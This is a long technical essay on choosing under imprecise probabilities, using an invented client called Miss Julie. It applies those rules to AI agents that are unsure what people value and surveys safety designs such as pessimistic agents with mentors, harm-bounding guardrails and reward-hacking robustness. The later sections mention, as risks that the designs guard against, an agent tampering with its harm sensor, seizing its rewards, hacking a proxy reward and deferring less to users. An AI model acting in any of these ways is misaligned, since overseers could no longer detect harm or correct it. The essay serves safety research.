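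Maximin rejects its own picks only if she is fairly unsure which menu is coming. In this example, the first menu's probability must be between 35% and 65%. If it is 10%, maximin ranks its own picks first, since they are worth about 6.3 and the best alternative has a lowest expected utility of 6.1. The cause is the same failure of independence as in Seidenfeld's tickets, with uncertainty about the menu in place of the coin. Pettigrew and colleagues note that any failure of independence produces a case of this kind.

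Miss Julie's instructions are always E-admissible if she follows one admitted distribution for every menu and treats the menu she gets as unrelated to the state of the world. But she can't follow one distribution for some menus and a conflicting one for others. In the table, each of the four options is E-admissible on its own menu. Betting on red is best only if the probability of blue is at most 7/30, and betting on "blue or yellow" is best only if it is at least 13/30. No distribution meets both conditions, so E-admissibility rejects instructions that combine these bets whenever she thinks either menu might come up. Levi's theory therefore allows each of Ellsberg's usual choices on its own, but would forbid her to leave the two together as instructions.

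She also must not choose between surviving options at random. Suppose the broker will offer her a ticket that pays £10 if the player wins, at a price that is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. She admits probabilities of a win from 0.25 to 0.75, so at any price between £2.50 and £7.50 she may either buy or refuse. If she tosses a coin at those prices, she does about 31p worse on average, under every admitted distribution, than if she buys whenever the price is below £5.

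Under the security rule, she would not need the coin toss, but she would buy such a ticket only below £2.50. She would issue one, and pay out the £10 herself if the player won, only for more than £7.50. Her buying policy fits a probability of 0.25 and her issuing policy fits 0.75, so the two don't work together as instructions when she might have to do either.

Maximality is more lenient, because it rejects instructions only if some single alternative is better under every admitted distribution. It rejects Ellsberg's pair when the two menus are equally likely and accepts it when the first has a probability of 10%. But if she assigns exact probabilities to a wide enough variety of menus, maximality again accepts only instructions that follow a single distribution.

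Defenders of maximin might say they meant it for ordinary decisions, not for choosing instructions. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that every choice of instructions has the same probabilities and payoffs as some ordinary choice, so the rule would have to treat the two differently for no stated reason. They also argue that the correct theory of rational choice could hardly forbid people to follow it.

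The result for E-admissibility is easier to resist. Miss Julie will get only one menu, so it isn't clear why her choice from it should be consistent with what she would have chosen from another. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge this doubt. They also deny that she must have a hidden exact opinion, the reading Levi rejected, because she still finds some options neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. But if she leaves instructions for everything in advance, her behaviour will look just like that of a strict Bayesian who picked one distribution from the set.

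### Plan ahead or decide at each step

A chooser can approach a series of decisions in two main ways. A *resolute* chooser selects the best whole plan at the start and carries it out, even at points where she would rather do something else. A step-by-step chooser begins with the last decision, works out what she would do there, and drops every plan that relies on her doing otherwise.

The approach makes a large difference for maximin. A resolute Miss Julie waits to see the coin, buys the matching ticket and gains 0.15, while one who decides step by step gains 0.10. The resolute Miss Julie also lets her friend speak and still bets on heads. But when each menu is equally likely, she leaves instructions to make the opposite of the usual Ellsberg choices, and maximin was attractive partly because it explained the usual ones.

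It is also unclear how she would keep to the plan. Edward McClennen, who proposed resolute choice, described it as cooperation between a person's present self and her later selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) questions whether this is psychologically feasible. Once the coin has landed heads, Miss Julie has to pay 0.35 for a ticket when she could take 0.05 instead, and by maximin the purchase is worth −0.10. She needs either a separate reason to keep to her plans or something that binds her, such as a broker with firm orders. Paying 0.40 before the toss bound her in this way, and it cost her an extra 0.05.

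The same paper suggests a less demanding goal, that she should never pay to avoid information. Getting information before a decision only adds to her possible plans, because she can base her choice on it or ignore it.

The two approaches conflict less under E-admissibility. Kikuti and colleagues point out that if part of a plan fails the test at its own stage, no E-admissible plan for the whole series contains it. She can therefore work backward from the last decision and discard the parts that fail without losing any acceptable plan. With maximin she would lose the best plan, because it includes buying ticket A after heads, which fails at that stage.

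This matters for computation because the number of plans grows quickly. Three options after each of ten possible messages give 59,049 plans. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) also describes a method that works through a tree part by part, keeping the optimal strategies for each part instead of listing all strategies first.

Discarding the options that aren't E-admissible at each stage isn't enough. Refusing each of Elga's bets is E-admissible at its own stage, but the plan of refusing both isn't, because taking both is better by 5 under every distribution. Miss Julie still has to compare whole plans at the start and remember the one she chose. She can then follow it without breaking her rule, because every step of an E-admissible plan is itself E-admissible when she reaches it. But she has to stop using the security rule to choose among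 E-admissible options, because it could lead her to abandon the plan, as it does after her friend has spoken.

Neither approach helps with decisions she didn't foresee. She could choose one admitted distribution in advance and use it whenever she has no plan, but she would lose most of her caution. If she uses 0.5 for match B, she will bet on it as readily as on match A. If she uses 0.25, she will refuse to back the first player but will back the second more eagerly than she would back either player in match A.

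## Applying the rules to an AI agent unsure what people value

So far, Miss Julie has known what she wants but been unsure about the players. An AI agent acting for her may instead know every timetable and price but not which outcome she would prefer.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study this problem as an *assistance game*. In the standard version, a human and a robot share one utility function, but only the human knows it, and the robot has to learn it from her behaviour. Each function that might be hers is a value hypothesis. If the agent gives hypothesis $V_i$ the weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, the expected utility of an option *a* is

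$$EU_w(a)=\sum_i w_i\,V_i(a)$$

A list of weights takes the place of a probability distribution here, so the agent can apply maximin or E-admissibility to a set of such lists.

Levi's framework already allows several utility functions. In his book *Hard Choices*, he argues that people must often act before they have balanced their competing values. *Value Structures* (2012), a chapter in the book's online edition, counts professional obligations, political loyalties and aesthetic values among the commitments that limit which utility functions a person may use. Gärdenfors and Sahlin set the case of several utility functions aside.

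### Someone else's values are facts

Levi denies that utility functions or credal probabilities are true or false. But *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) distinguishes an attitude from the biographical claim that somebody holds it. In the paper's example, two leaders, George and Tony, disagree about how a war will go. The claim that George holds certain probabilities is true or false, even though the probabilities themselves are not.

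"Miss Julie would rather travel than stay at home" is a biographical claim too. Her agent can be right or wrong about it, collect evidence for it and give it a probability. Levi's objection to ranking credal distributions by reliability therefore doesn't apply to value hypotheses of this kind, and the agent can also average them.

Levi pairs every admitted probability distribution with every admitted utility function, which can mislead the agent when a person's values are linked to other facts it is unsure of. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether Miss Julie has hurt her knee or whether she wants to travel. If she is hurt, she probably wants to stay. The pairing leaves out this link, but a single probability distribution over the combinations of injury and preference can represent it.

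Miss Julie may also be undecided. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, and a slightly larger contribution to the war would not have settled the choice. If the options had been equally good, any small improvement to one should have made it the better option. In such a case, both utility functions may be permissible for him without either being the right one. Averaging them would then attribute to him a compromise he hasn't made.

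In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross propose a rule similar to Levi's, under which an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to permissible preferences. They object to the dominant views partly because people who give some credence to an indeterminate theory of value cannot apply them.

### Two plans and a question

The following case and its numbers are invented. At two in the morning, an airline cancels Miss Julie's flight to a tennis tournament. Her agent can book the last seat on another flight (plan X), cancel the trip for a full refund (plan Y), or wake her and ask. Under hypothesis V1, she cares most about the tournament. Under V2, she would rather have the money and a quiet weekend.

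| Option | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | −10 |
| Plan Y | −10 | 10 |
| Ask first | 4 | 4 |

Asking gets her the right plan, which is worth 10, and costs her 6 in lost sleep.

Under maximin, the agent asks, because the lowest score for asking is 4 and the lowest for each plan is −10. Under E-admissibility, the agent may not ask if it admits only V1 and V2, because X is better than asking under V1 and Y is better than asking under V2.

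Now let the agent give V1 a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Plan X is worth 20*w* − 10, plan Y is worth 10 − 20*w*, and asking is always worth 4. Asking is therefore best, or tied for best, when *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Once the agent admits these mixtures, E-admissibility allows it to ask.

An agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true has good reason to admit mixtures of V1 and V2, because a mixture represents its uncertainty between them. If it admits only the two extremes, it considers what to do if it were sure of one or the other, but not what to do while unsure.

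Ruling out asking can lead the agent to a clearly worse choice. If it instead tosses a fair coin between X and Y, the expected value is 0 under both hypotheses, whereas asking has an expected value of 4 under both.

Levi's paper on George and Tony gives a test for compromises like this one. He rescales each person's evaluation so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A compromise is *second worst* if it scores below 0.5 for both people. In that case, no weighted average of their evaluations makes it best. On this scale, asking scores 0.7 under each hypothesis, so it is not second worst. If the penalty for waking her were 11 instead of 6, asking would score 0.45, and E-admissibility would forbid it even if every weighted average were allowed.

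Levi is also too generous in claiming that only second-worst compromises fail if the agent admits every average. A compromise that scores 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other isn't second worst by his definition, but no average makes it best. Some average makes a compromise best only if its two scores add up to at least 1. If they don't, the agent can do better under both hypotheses by tossing a suitably weighted coin between the two extreme plans. In this example, a coin that picks the first plan 70% of the time gives expected scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

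### Adding a third hypothesis

We now add V3, under which Miss Julie dreads being woken far more than she cares about the trip, so X and Y each score −5 and asking scores −100.

| Admitted set | Maximin chooses | E-admissibility allows |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Ask | X, Y |
| V1, V2 and their mixtures | Ask | X, Y, ask |
| V1, V2 and V3 | X or Y (tied) | X, Y |
| V1, V2, V3 and all mixtures | X or Y (tied) | X, Y, ask |

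Adding V3 makes the maximin agent stop asking, because the lowest score for asking is now −100. Under E-admissibility, adding V3 rules out no option, because an option that is best under one admitted distribution is still best under it after the agent admits others. A larger set of distributions can therefore only add options.

Levi's full procedure is less stable than its first step, E-admissibility. When the agent admits V1, V2 and their mixtures, all three options are E-admissible, and a security rule that compares their lowest scores selects asking. If the agent also admits V3, all three options are still E-admissible, but the security rule selects X or Y, as maximin does.

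Suppose V3 is false and the agent was wrong to admit it. A maximin agent then chooses a plan worth either 10 or −10 over asking a question worth 4. If V1 and V2 are equally probable, it does 4 worse on average than if it had asked, and 14 worse if it picks the wrong plan.

Under E-admissibility, wrongly admitting V3 does no harm in this example, but it could make a bad option permissible. Suppose plan Z cancels every trip Miss Julie has booked this year to prevent further disturbances from airlines. It scores −50 under V1 and V2 and 0 under V3. Once the agent admits V3, Z is best under an admitted hypothesis, so E-admissibility allows it. Maximin would reject Z because X and Y never score below −10. The security rule would reject it too, but an agent that picked at random from the allowed options might well choose it.

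If V3 is true and the agent leaves it out, the agent following maximin wakes Miss Julie, which scores −100, when either plan would have scored −5. The agent makes the same mistake under E-admissibility with the security rule if it admits the mixtures of V1 and V2. That rule also forbids plan Z, which she would have wanted. If the agent leaves out V2 instead, it books the flight under either rule, and if V2 is true, Miss Julie gets −10 instead of 10.

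The agent can put an upper limit ε on V3's weight instead of either ignoring V3 or considering what to do if V3 were certain. Suppose V1 gets between 30% and 70% of the remaining weight and V2 gets the rest. The lowest value of asking is then 4 − 104ε, and the lowest value of each plan is −4 − ε. Under maximin, the agent asks unless ε exceeds 8/103, or about 7.8%. If the agent has grounds for setting such a limit, doing so uses more of what it knows than a threshold does.

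### What speaks for a cut-off

Since value hypotheses can have probabilities, the agent could drop both rules and maximise expected value. If V3 has a probability of 1% and V1 and V2 have 49.5% each, asking has an expected value of 2.96 and each plan has −0.05, so the agent asks. The unlikely hypothesis slightly reduces the value of asking but doesn't determine the agent's choice.

The agent may lack good grounds for exact probabilities, as in match B, which is one reason not to rely on averages. It could instead use a set of probability distributions. But neither rule gives any guidance unless the hypotheses are restricted in some way. For every option, some conceivable utility function ranks it highest and another ranks it lowest. If the agent admits all of these functions, E-admissibility rules out no option, and maximin rates all options equally because each one's lowest score is the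 bottom of the scale.

A cut-off can also protect the agent from a hypothesis with extreme scores. If asking scores −1,000 under V3 instead of −100, its average value falls to −6.04, and V3 determines the choice despite having a probability of only 1%. A 5% cut-off on probability would exclude V3. This is an improvement only if the −1,000 is more likely to be a fault in the agent's model than a fact about Miss Julie. If being woken might be that bad for her, the agent should take a 1% risk of it seriously.

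Cutting by probability has its own defect, because the result depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose the designer splits V1, which has a probability of 49.5%, into twenty equally probable versions that differ over which seat she likes. Each has a probability of about 2.5%, so a 5% cut-off removes all twenty, and the agent stops considering that she might want to see the tournament. A relative-likelihood cut-off avoids this, because adding versions doesn't change how well each one predicts her past choices, but it still favours tailor-made hypotheses like the rigged lottery.

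### Comparing scores across hypotheses

All these calculations assume that a score of 4 under V1 means the same as a score of 4 under V2. Utility functions have no natural zero point or unit, which is why Levi can rescale George's and Tony's evaluations as he likes. If V1 is true, Miss Julie makes the same choices whether X, Y and asking score 10, −10 and 4, or −40, −60 and −46. An agent that learns only from such choices cannot tell which set of numbers to compare with V2's scores.

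The second set comes from subtracting 50 from every V1 score. The lowest scores over V1 and V2 are then −40 for X, −60 for Y and −46 for asking. A maximin agent now books the flight without asking, although nothing about Miss Julie has changed. E-admissibility permits the same options as before, because for any given weights the subtraction lowers the weighted averages of all three equally. But if all three options pass and the agent then applies the security rule, which compares their lowest scores, it also switches from asking to X.

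Changing the unit can upset E-admissibility too. Multiply the original V1 scores by 100, so that X scores 1,000, Y −1,000 and asking 400. Suppose the agent gives V1 a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Even at 0.3, X is worth 293 and asking about 123, so X is the only option allowed. Maximin over these mixtures also switches from asking to X. (Over V1 and V2 alone it still asks, because the lowest score for asking is still 4.)

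The limits on the weights cause this. After the multiplication, asking is still best when V1's weight is between about 0.4% and 2.3%. An agent that admits every weight from 0 to 1 therefore still allows asking, however much the designer stretches either scale. Once the agent uses evidence to narrow the weights, it also has to know how the scales compare.

One remedy is to rescale every hypothesis so that the best available option scores 1 and the worst scores 0, but the scores then depend on which options are available. With the original options, asking scores 0.7 under both V1 and V2, and maximin selects it. Suppose the airline adds an offer that takes away Miss Julie's right to attend any future tournament, which scores −990 under V1 and −10 under V2 before rescaling. Plan Y's rescaled score under V1 then rises from 0 to 0.98, and its score under V2 remains 1. Maximin now selects plan Y,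 which cancels the trip, because of an offer that no sensible agent would accept.

Another remedy is to compare options by their regret, which is how far each falls short of the best option under the same hypothesis. Asking has a regret of 6 under both V1 and V2, while each plan has a regret of 20 under one of them. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret therefore favours asking, and subtracting 50 from V1 doesn't change that. Multiplying V1 by 100 still changes the choice, because asking then has a regret of 600 under V1. The rule now chooses X, whose largest regret is still 20.

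Tying the scales to something that matters equally under each hypothesis is more promising. V1 and V2 disagree about the tournament but agree about lost sleep, so the agent could use an ordinary night at home as its zero and a broken night as its unit. That would rule out both multiplying V1 by 100 and subtracting 50 from it. V3 needs a different anchor, perhaps a sum of money, because it disagrees with the others about broken nights. Hypotheses about what one person wants will usually share some anchor, but there may be none that everyone accepts for rival moral outlooks or the wants of different people.

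### Which allowed option should the agent take?

E-admissibility can leave the agent with several options and no way to choose among them. Wang argues that current AI agents don't detect when this happens. At each time step, a self-driving car's planner combines safety, comfort, progress and other objectives into a weighted sum and takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible ethical judgment. The usual alternative, *Pareto optimisation*, keeps an option if no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. It cannot distinguish a hard choice from a tie, or even from an easy choice. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal.

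An agent that admits a limited range of weights can distinguish hard choices from easy ones and from ties. Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 4 for architecture, Barcelona scores the reverse, and the agent admits any weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6. Both cities are then worth between 5.6 and 6.4, but each scores higher under some of the weights. This remains true if Lisbon adds a free breakfast worth 0.1, so the choice counts as hard by the small-improvement test. If one city scored higher under every admitted weight, the choice would be easy, and if the two tied under every weight, they would be equally good. The designer still has to justify the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but that is less demanding than justifying a single weight.

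A security rule could settle the choice, but Levi lets a person's values determine what counts as a worst case, and under one definition he allows, the rule doesn't settle it. If the designer makes the decision, the agent relies on the designer's values where it doesn't know Miss Julie's. She may like to gamble and would then hate an assistant that always protected her from the worst case.

A random pick avoids that. Wang finds it entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting for a choice like the student's. Picking at random can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the agent has booked Lisbon with the free breakfast. A travel company offers to swap the booking for Barcelona, and the agent may accept, since both are allowed. The company then offers to swap Barcelona for Lisbon without breakfast, and the agent may accept again. It would then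 have a booking that is worse than its original one under every admitted weight. To prevent this, the agent has to remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse than that under all the admitted weights.

People can also settle a hard choice by thinking it over until they form a preference. Wang doubts that AI agents can do this, since they would have to modify their own objectives, and sees difficult trade-offs in giving them the autonomy to do so. A more immediate objection is that an agent acting for someone else, such as Miss Julie, would end up with a preference that she had never formed.

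The agent could ask her instead, but asking carries a penalty, so the agent should compare it with the other options from the start. If it instead asks whenever several other options survive, it will wake her even when it has found that asking is best under no admitted distribution. The penalty also determines how unsure the agent must be for asking to be worthwhile. Asking is best when V1's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7 if the penalty is 6, and between 0.05 and 0.95 if the penalty is 1.

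These figures assume that she knows the answer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between alternatives she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently when it asks again. They also cite an earlier result that a robot too certain of what a human wants has less reason to defer to her if it considers her irrational. An agent that insists on an answer from someone who is torn may therefore learn to consult her less. Developers often train language models on such forced choices, showing people two responses and asking which is better without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

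Miss Julie's agent should therefore accept "I can't decide" as an answer. It has still lost the 6 for waking her, but it now knows that the remaining indecision is hers. This makes a random pick between X and Y easier to defend than it was before the agent asked, when she might have been able to tell it that one of the plans was a mistake.

An agent does not always have time to ask people what they value. A car cannot consult its passengers at every time step, and Wang argues that putting a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings. But people can sometimes answer in advance. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. The researchers identified the policies that did worse than another on every measure and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. The policy it adopts will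 rank patients automatically when a liver arrives. Miss Julie could likewise tell her agent before she goes to bed what to do if the airline cancels, or how much has to be at stake before it may wake her.

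## Agent designs that already use a cut-off

Miss Julie can leave instructions only for situations she has thought of, but researchers have designed agents meant to stay careful in situations nobody listed. Several of these designs resemble Gärdenfors and Sahlin's procedure in that they rank hypotheses, drop the lowest-ranked ones and guard against the worst of the rest.

### Keeping the likeliest world-models

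*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent has a list of world-models, each giving the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions, and it updates each model's probability by Bayes' rule. At every step it admits models in descending order of probability until their total probability exceeds a set threshold β. It then follows the policy, or complete plan of action, whose lowest expected reward over the admitted models is highest.

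Suppose five models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01. With β at 0.9 the agent admits the first three, and with β at 0.98 it admits the first four. The dropped models always have a combined probability below 1 − β, so Cohen and Hutter set a limit on epistemic risk and derive the threshold from it, whereas Gärdenfors and Sahlin start with the threshold. Requiring a total share of belief also works better than requiring a minimum probability for each model when the designer has split one hypothesis into many. If twenty versions have a probability of 2.5% each and a rival has 50%, an agent with β at 0.95 keeps nineteen of the twenty.

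An agent that plans for the worst will avoid anything unfamiliar, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is 0.

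Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ be the true world-model and *w*(μ) its starting probability. For every event *E* that is simple enough to compute, the agent's list also contains a twin of μ, which makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Let *c* be the twin's starting probability divided by μ's. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

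$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)}$$

Until *E* happens, the twin predicts just as well as the truth, μ, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to μ's. If the agent admits the twin, any action that causes *E* has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. The designer doesn't have to describe *E* or even think of it.

The theorem can require a very high β. If *w*(μ) is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, β must be at least 99.99995% to keep the risk to 5%. Cohen and Hutter point out that μ's probability could rise if the mentor chooses the actions for a long period before the agent takes over. A harder problem is that the theorem covers welcome events as well as catastrophes, so an agent this cautious is also unlikely to do anything useful that the mentor hasn't already done.

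Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it defers falls to 0. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. But the proofs give no upper bound on how long any of this takes. They also assume that the true world-model and the mentor's real policy are on the agent's lists, and that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments, and the agent can be computed in practice only with very simple models.

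*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applies similar caution to an agent that copies a demonstrator. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any admitted model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to booking a flight and 30% to cancelling, and another assigns 40% and 60%. The agent books with a probability of 40%, cancels with 30% and asks for help with 30%. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes keeping a reward-seeking agent close to such an imitator, and lets it refuse to pick any action.

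### Bounding the probability of harm

Caution can also come from outside the agent, through a guardrail that vetoes its actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) rank theories of the world by their probability given the data. Their guardrail admits a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example with five models, the third model's share of this combined probability is 0.1 out of 0.95, or about 11%, and the fourth's is 0.04 out of 0.99, or about 4%. The guardrail therefore admits three models when α is 0.1 and four when α is 0.04.

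The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is above a limit *C* under any admitted theory. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory with a probability of 99%, and a 90% chance under a theory with a probability of 1%. The weighted average is about 1%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the action at a limit of 5%. With α at 0.005, this guardrail admits the second theory and blocks the action.

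Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest admitted figure if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability. This holds because the chance that evidence ever pushes the true theory's probability below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If that starting value is 0.01 and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.0005. When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail needs no α. It can use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which never understates the true risk after enough data, though the proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

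The guardrails were tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no features, which gave 1,024 equally probable theories, and the machine exploded and killed the agent if a reward was too high. The test ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 rounds each. When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. It rejected few actions when α was near 1, and the agent often died. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

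The theorem gives little assurance at those middling values. Each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, well within the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. Limiting the risk of each action can also allow a large total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when *C* was 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

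A low α may also help stop an agent from tampering with the sensor that records harm, so that harm happens but goes unrecorded. If one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm, the two make the same predictions while the sensor works, and no evidence separates them. A guardrail with a low enough α keeps both theories, and it can then block tampering if tampering counts as harm under the first. Cohen and Hutter give a similar, informal argument about an agent that could seize control of its own rewards.

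Later work puts the guardrail inside a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the guardrail acts when the estimated probability of harm crosses a set threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues compare the log-odds of harm when the system answers and when it abstains. If the probability of harm is 1% when it abstains and 3% when it answers, the log-odds differ by about 1.1, so a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. This version uses one approximate average over theories, with no cut-off on them, so an improbable theory of disaster counts only in proportion to its probability.

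The 2026 proof addresses another danger, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. The probability of this is at most *CR*. Before training, dangerous predictors make up at most a share *R* of the predictors at any level of training loss, and training can multiply that share by at most *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, but they don't prove it. Their guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from the data.

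### Admitting rewards that resemble a proxy

These designs mostly rank theories about the world, but a cut-off can also apply to hypotheses about what people want. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) admits every reward function that fits what is known so far about a user's wishes and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) address reward hacking. An agent that too eagerly pursues a proxy, the designer's stand-in for the true reward function, may do worse by the true reward than an existing reference policy. They admit all reward functions that have a correlation of *r* with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits, and train the agent by maximin over them. For a policy that raises the proxy reward, the worst case is no worse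 at higher correlations, so *r* works as a threshold.

Let *g* be the policy's gain on the proxy over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far its behaviour departs from that policy's. If the true reward is in the admitted set and the policy stays within situations the reference policy visits, then

$$\text{true gain}\ge r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Suppose *r* is 0.7 and *g* is 1. If χ² is 1.5, the true gain is at least about 0.2. If χ² is 3, the lower bound falls to about −0.3, so the agent may have made things worse.

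This approach also makes scores comparable across hypotheses, because every admitted reward has the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. But it assumes that the stakes are the same whichever hypothesis is true. That is doubtful for Miss Julie, who might care very little or a great deal about which plan her agent picks.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including simulations of traffic and a pandemic, and the training of a language model. Its policies had better worst-case returns than those of a method that optimises a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy, and they stayed competitive on the true reward. A variant that admitted only weighted sums of known features lost much of its advantage when the evaluation used features it had left out. The values of *r* ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.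 Liu and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose *r*, so they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This favours the value that makes the guarantee look best, which may not be the one the evidence supports.

### Worst cases without a ranking

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, is motivated by the concern that the truth will not be on the agent's list of hypotheses. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give the example of two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from a list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself. In that case, if one player uses a listed strategy, the other must use an unlisted one, so at least one of them faces an opponent it has no hypothesis for.

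An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. One hypothesis might be that a tennis player's chance of winning always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with no claim about how it changes from match to match. Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions that includes its boundary. The agent doesn't rank these distributions by reliability, and it judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option.

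In a *robust bandit*, the agent repeatedly picks an option and sees the outcome. The agent has a list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and in each round an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. Let *V* be the highest expected reward per round that someone who knows the true hypothesis can guarantee. The agent's regret after *T* rounds is *TV* minus its expected total reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) showed that for a large class of these problems, the agent can keep regret growing only like the square root of *T*, so a hundred times as many rounds lead to roughly ten times the regret. Kosoy and Pathak later found a special case in which a computer can achieve this in a reasonable time. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method for them.

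Their learner is pessimistic within a hypothesis and optimistic between hypotheses. It estimates the worst case for each option, erring on the high side, then picks the option with the highest estimate and corrects that estimate if the outcomes are worse than expected. This is sensible when a bad pick affects only one round, but it would be reckless in a world with irreversible mistakes, which is the kind Cohen and Hutter had in mind.

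*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems. When the agent learns something, it also carries forward what its plan would have earned if it had learned the opposite. This would change what a maximin chooser does with Seidenfeld's tickets. Without this update, she refuses to buy ticket A once the coin has landed heads. With it, she would also count the purchase of ticket B that she planned for tails, so she would value the whole plan and buy ticket A, which in effect makes her a resolute chooser.

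In the main test of caution, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a stated probability that the world is risky and maximise expected reward.

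| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starts at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starts at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian with the right starting probability, and much better than one whose starting probability is badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to a high regret of 39.6, as much as an agent would lose by taking the worse arm 99 times.

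A cut-off on probability would not let an agent both avoid most of the catastrophes in the third row and keep the good arm in the last row. An agent that initially gives the risky world a 1% probability drops that world if β is 95% and keeps it if β is 99.9%. With the higher β, it would avoid most of the catastrophes but presumably also give up the good arm, because it starts with the same beliefs in both rows.

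### Agents and E-admissibility

Nobody appears to have tested an AI agent that chooses by E-admissibility, although the theory for one exists. For instance, *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) applies the rule when a person has supplied only a limited number of choices. An agent that has watched its user for a while has roughly this kind of information. One obstacle is that the rule returns a set of options without ranking them, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes, while most learning algorithms work by raising a single score.

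The most similar method in common use is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and does what is best under it, so every choice is best under some hypothesis. An agent that drew V1 or V2 would never wake Miss Julie to ask, since asking is best under neither. Aryal and colleagues included Thompson sampling in the trap experiment. With the wrong starting probability in mostly risky worlds, its catastrophe rate was 64.5%, almost the same as for the agent that maximised expected reward.

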